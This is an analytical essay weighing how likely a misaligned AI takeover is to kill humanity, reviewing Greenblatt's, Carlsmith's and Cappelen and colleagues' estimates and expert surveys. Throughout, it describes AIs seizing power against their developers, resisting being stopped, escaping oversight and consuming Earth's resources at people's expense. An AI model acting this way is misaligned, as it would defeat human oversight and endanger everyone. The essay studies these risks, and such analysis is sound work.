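*Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* rejects the hope that AIs would preserve humans as people preserve nature. Conservation often loses out when people want something else. Even keen conservationists might remove mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI might edit humans in the same spirit.

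These examples show that an AI that cared slightly about people could easily produce a bad future, but they are much weaker evidence for extinction, because people survive in several of them. Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer them as forecasts, because they expect AI not to care about people at all.

A commenter on Soares's post suggested a simpler way an AI might care about humans. It might respect the boundaries of any creature that matters morally. It would have no interest in creating humans but would leave existing ones alone. This avoids many of the problems on the list, because the AI wouldn't have to grant wishes or decide what was good for people. But it would still have to give up some resources to keep them alive.

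Even a billionth of an AI's resources could be large enough that it would let humans die rather than give it up. A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that loses one point for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. Killing all eight billion people would lose it as many points as it would gain from using eight million stars. If the AI could reach a billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, a trillionth of those stars would be 100 million, so it would let everyone die to avoid losing even that fraction.

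People would be safer if the AI set aside a fixed share of its resources for its minor concerns, or if it valued each additional star less than the one before. So even if an AI cares slightly about people, the outcome depends on how it trades that concern off against everything else it wants.

An AI might also spare people because others would reward it for doing so. Greenblatt suggests that it might expect to meet aliens who would pay it to keep people alive. He also considers acausal trade, in which parties that can never communicate cooperate because each predicts what the other will do. For example, humans who had kept control elsewhere might simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had taken over, and reward the ones that treated people well. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would have a reason to treat people well.

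Soares wrote that one theory of this sort of cooperation had always looked like "mumbojumbo" to him, but he thought it plausible that an AI might store copies of human brains and sell them to aliens. No one can currently test by experiment how likely these possibilities are, and they give people little reason to expect to go on living on Earth.

### Survivors

People who hid from an AI would face a different problem from the survivors of a nuclear war. AISafety.info's *If we go extinct due to misaligned AI* observes that the AI would still be there afterwards, using the sunlight and materials that living things need. People in a bunker or on a remote island would have to outlast the AI's industry, which might never stop.

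The AI might also search for survivors to stop them from building a rival. This seems a weak reason to hunt down a few hundred people with no chip factories or power stations. Continued industrial growth is a greater danger to them.

An AI that cared slightly about people might deliberately keep some alive. Greenblatt thinks it could boil the oceans and destroy all other life while keeping humans in a shelter. This would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth. Storing people as digital copies of their brains would take even fewer, perhaps a trillionth or less of the AI's total. The less the AI cared about people, the more likely it would be to choose one of these options over preserving the Earth.

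Humanity could therefore survive on an Earth that had become uninhabitable, but only for as long as the AI kept the shelter running.

### Estimates of the deaths

Greenblatt makes the most detailed estimate, which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative subject. He assumes that AIs working against their developers' intentions have already seized effectively all power. He counts humanity as extinct if the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years. People who agree to become digital copies don't count as dead, but people who are forced to become copies may count.

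His calculation for industrial expansion begins with an 85% chance that AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. He then allows a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, because the AIs are impatient, locked in a race or too careless to act on it. This leaves people protected in about 70% of cases:

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

He also sees perhaps a 30% chance that the motive makes up more than a thousandth of what the AIs care about. A motive that large would overcome many of these obstacles. Some AIs also might not want to expand quickly. After adjusting for both possibilities, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity at about 25%.

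| Cause | Chance that many or most people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs actively want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | No separate figure, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

Combining these roughly, Greenblatt arrives at a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so overall about half of humanity would die:

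0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

Christiano reached a similar figure with less detailed reasoning, putting the chance that an AI takeover kills billions at about 50%. In an earlier comment on Soares's post, Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people and, if they did, a two-thirds chance that they would kill everyone. He later lowered the first estimate to about 20%. These are personal judgements about something that has never happened, so a change of this size isn't surprising.

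In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, although they say their book's title doesn't express complete certainty. They compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might conceivably save the friend.

Most of the gap comes from the first number in Greenblatt's calculation, the 85% chance that AIs would care even slightly. The reader who proposed the scoring with stars put that chance at no more than 10% to 15%. If it is 15%, and Greenblatt's estimate of the chance that a small motive is enough is right, people would be protected from industrial expansion in only about one case in eight. A large share of humanity would then die in most takeovers, unless the AIs did not want to expand.

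## How likely the whole chain is

Humanity dies out in the way the five-premise argument describes only if all five premises hold. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true and the five are independent, the chance that they are all true is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

If each of the five premises has a 50% chance of being true, multiplying those chances gives 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03. If each has an 80% chance, the result is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. So two people who both find every premise fairly plausible can give probabilities of extinction that differ tenfold.

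### Why the simple product misleads

The premises aren't independent. A system able to defeat every attempt to stop it could probably also run mines and power stations, so the second premise makes the third more likely. The second premise is also linked to the fifth. If training fails to make AI systems care what people want, they are more likely both to resist being stopped and to ignore the limits of what humans can survive.

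Suppose the future is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. In a dangerous future each premise has a 90% chance of being true, and in a safe one each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, every premise has a 50% chance, but all five are true about 30% of the time:

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.30

That figure, about 30%, is ten times what it would be if the premises were independent. It equals the product of the probabilities of each premise given that the earlier ones are true, which here are 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%.

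Dependence between the steps can also lower the probability of the whole chain. If an escaped system killed thousands of people, frightened governments might shut down other systems, which would make the later steps less likely.

Splitting a claim into more steps can lower its estimated probability even if nothing about the world has changed. Suppose a claim rests on five premises, each with an 80% chance, and someone divides each premise into two equally likely parts. Each part should then get about 89%. But people are often reluctant to go so high, and if they give every part 80%, the estimate for the whole claim falls from 33% to 11%.

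In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him roughly even odds at each, and put his overall chance at about 2%. Trump won the nomination, though one result can't prove that the estimate was wrong. But a candidate who gets through the early stages has shown he is stronger than he looked, so Silver should have given Trump better than even odds at the later ones. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

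People also make the opposite mistake and often find a detailed story more believable than a bare claim, although every added detail makes it less likely. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is a useful check, as long as each probability is estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI is the best-known calculation of this kind. In 2021 he gave these probabilities, each on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened:

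1. By 2070, people can affordably build AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make plans and understand how power works: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
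5. This grows until they have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity: 40%.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product of these probabilities is about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate, and *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives his final figure as more than 10%. Raising only the two 40% figures, to 60%, would increase the product from about 5% to 12%.

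Reviewers who used the same six steps reached very different estimates. Soares's was at least 77% and Thorstad's was 0.00002%, nearly four million times smaller. The steps help show where two people disagree, but they don't resolve the disagreement.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity might escape. They consider four ways:

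- **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard, and AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful.
- **Alignment:** very powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

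Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues therefore multiply the chances of failure, each time assuming that the earlier escapes have already failed. They work through several imaginary estimators:

| Estimator | Technical plateau succeeds | Cultural plateau succeeds | Alignment succeeds | Oversight succeeds | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
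| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist's chance of survival is 99.99%, about three times the pessimist's 34%. Cappelen and colleagues write that it is 6,561 times the pessimist's, but that figure is the ratio of the pessimist's chance of destruction to the optimist's.

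They conclude that the risk is at least 5%, because each escape faces a serious obstacle and the strong optimist's confidence is hard to justify. Countries that want the benefits of AI have a reason to break a ban, for instance, and oversight has to become more reliable as AI becomes more powerful. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must still give alignment and oversight together at least 75% to keep the total below 5%:

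0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05

This is a fair challenge to anyone who is sure that humanity will be fine, because they are relying on at least one of the escapes. But the 5% comes from probabilities that Cappelen and colleagues consider moderate, and no measurements support those probabilities. The result also depends on how many escapes they list, and they accept that there might be others. A fifth escape with a 50% chance of working would halve every figure in the last column.

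Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, so a ban has to last that long to count as a success. Someone could think a ban would probably hold for 30 years and still give it a very low chance of success.

They also suggest that people who put their hopes in a ban should plan to use AI accidents to win support for one. A bad outcome at one step could then improve the odds at another. If they are right, the chance of a successful ban depends on how people respond to events such as those of July 2026, so it can't be a fixed number in the formula.

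### What the two estimates leave out

Both estimates cover the first two premises of the extinction argument fairly well. Carlsmith's first two steps and the two plateaus are about whether anyone will build AI powerful enough to transform the Earth. His next three steps, along with alignment and oversight, are about whether people could lose the ability to stop it.

Neither estimate is much help in judging the other three premises. Carlsmith's last step is a value judgement about whether permanent disempowerment would ruin humanity's future, and people could be disempowered on a habitable planet. Cappelen and colleagues explicitly don't address how AI would destroy humanity. Alignment is relevant to the fifth premise, because a system that wanted people to live would keep the Earth livable, but neither calculation includes a step for how much the planet would change or how much change people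 could survive.

The chance of extinction is the chance that people lose control multiplied by the chance that they then die. Using Greenblatt's rough 25% for extinction after an AI takeover would reduce Carlsmith's 10% to 2.5%. Yudkowsky and Soares think death is overwhelmingly likely after a takeover, which would leave the 10% almost unchanged. People who agree about everything up to the takeover could therefore give estimates that differ almost fourfold, only because they disagree about whether the Earth would stay habitable.

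Carlsmith's figure may also be too low because it covers only systems that seek power, which excludes futures in which people become dependent on AI that doesn't seek power. Cappelen and colleagues estimate the probability of a wider range of outcomes. They include cases in which terrorists use AI to destroy humanity, which the five-premise argument leaves out, as well as near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count futures in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their own lives.

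### Surveys and public figures

Public estimates also differ in the event and time span they cover. On 9 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that he also said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that the number wasn't an official Anthropic estimate and that he considered the risk from current models low. Because Hubinger was estimating extinction within a decade, his figure is a much stronger claim than a 10% chance of losing control this century. It is still far below the 35% and 50% that Critch gave in 2024 for his two routes.

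The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, regularly questions AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting shorter-term events. Its panel of May and June 2026 estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. According to Insider.gr's Greek report of a Bloomberg article, the median expert put the chance at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%.

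The answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 2% chance by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

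Much of this risk is unrelated to the Earth becoming uninhabitable. Panel members mentioned engineered diseases, autonomous weapons and nuclear escalation as well as runaway AI. A catastrophe that killed 10% of people would also leave more than seven billion alive.

In its 2022 tournament, the institute asked about catastrophe and extinction separately. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives the median forecasts for 2100. AI experts put catastrophe at 12% and extinction at 3%, while superforecasters put them at 2.1% and 0.38%. Both groups thought extinction was only about a fifth to a quarter as likely as catastrophe, even though the tournament counted humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people were left. The experts' figure for catastrophe was higher in 2022 than in 2026, but different people answered, so this isn't good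 evidence that experts have become less worried.

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". That category is not precisely defined and might include a permanent dictatorship.

The same survey shows how much wording can matter. One group of researchers gave a median probability of 5% to future AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group gave a median of 10% to the same outcome happening because humans couldn't control AI, even though this is a special case of the first event and so can't be more likely.

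The main figures are easier to compare side by side:

| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Over 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Permanent disempowerment that amounts to an existential catastrophe | By 2070 | Over 10% |
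| AI researchers, 2023 survey | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome of human-level AI | No deadline | 5% |
| AI experts, 2026 panel | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 panel | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | 2.4% |

### Whether the numbers mean anything

Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that percentages like Hubinger's are "absolutely unscientific" and that the situation is still controllable (Prothom Alo). Gold (2026) points out in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. But when the head of alignment science at an AI company says "10%", most people assume they are hearing an expert measurement.

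Gold is right that these figures aren't measurements, and the disagreement among informed people confirms it. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and had them look for the questions that divided them. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Superforecasters have earned some trust on elections and wars, where they soon learn whether they were right, but if a forecast of extinction came true, no one would be left to score it.

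People who refuse to give a number still have to judge how large the risk is. A government that decides to do nothing about it, for example, is treating it as small.

Researchers can at least check forecasts of smaller disasters. The institute's 2026 panel also estimated the chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Researchers will eventually be able to use those forecasts to judge who understands AI accidents better, but someone who predicts smaller disasters correctly could still be wrong about extinction.

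Other sceptics reject the scenario as well as the number. In September 2026 Will Douglas Heaven, MIT Technology Review's senior editor for AI, and a colleague answered readers' questions in an article also published in Japanese as MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIは人類を滅ぼすのか？*. Heaven thought AI might kill some people, for instance through a cyberattack on vital infrastructure, but said it could not kill everyone. A Turkish version, Halk TV's *Yapay zekâ gerçekten hepimizi mahvedebilir mi?*, includes his reason, that the frightening stories have no connection to what the technology can do or where it is heading. Business Today, evidently summarising his position, says there is no realistic pathway to extinction from present AI capabilities.

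Few people would dispute this about present systems. Hubinger also rates the risk from them as low, and no existing robots could run a mine, a chip factory and a power grid without people. Heaven and Hubinger disagree about where the technology is heading, and what AI can't do today is weak evidence of what it will be able to do in the 2030s.

Heaven's colleague Grace Huckins also thought extinction unlikely. But she noticed that the pessimists' predictions about AI's abilities, and about how hard it is to make AI behave as people want, had been uncomfortably accurate in recent years. That record is a reason to take their views on the first two premises seriously. It is much weaker evidence about whether the Earth would stay habitable, because nobody has yet been able to test a prediction about that.
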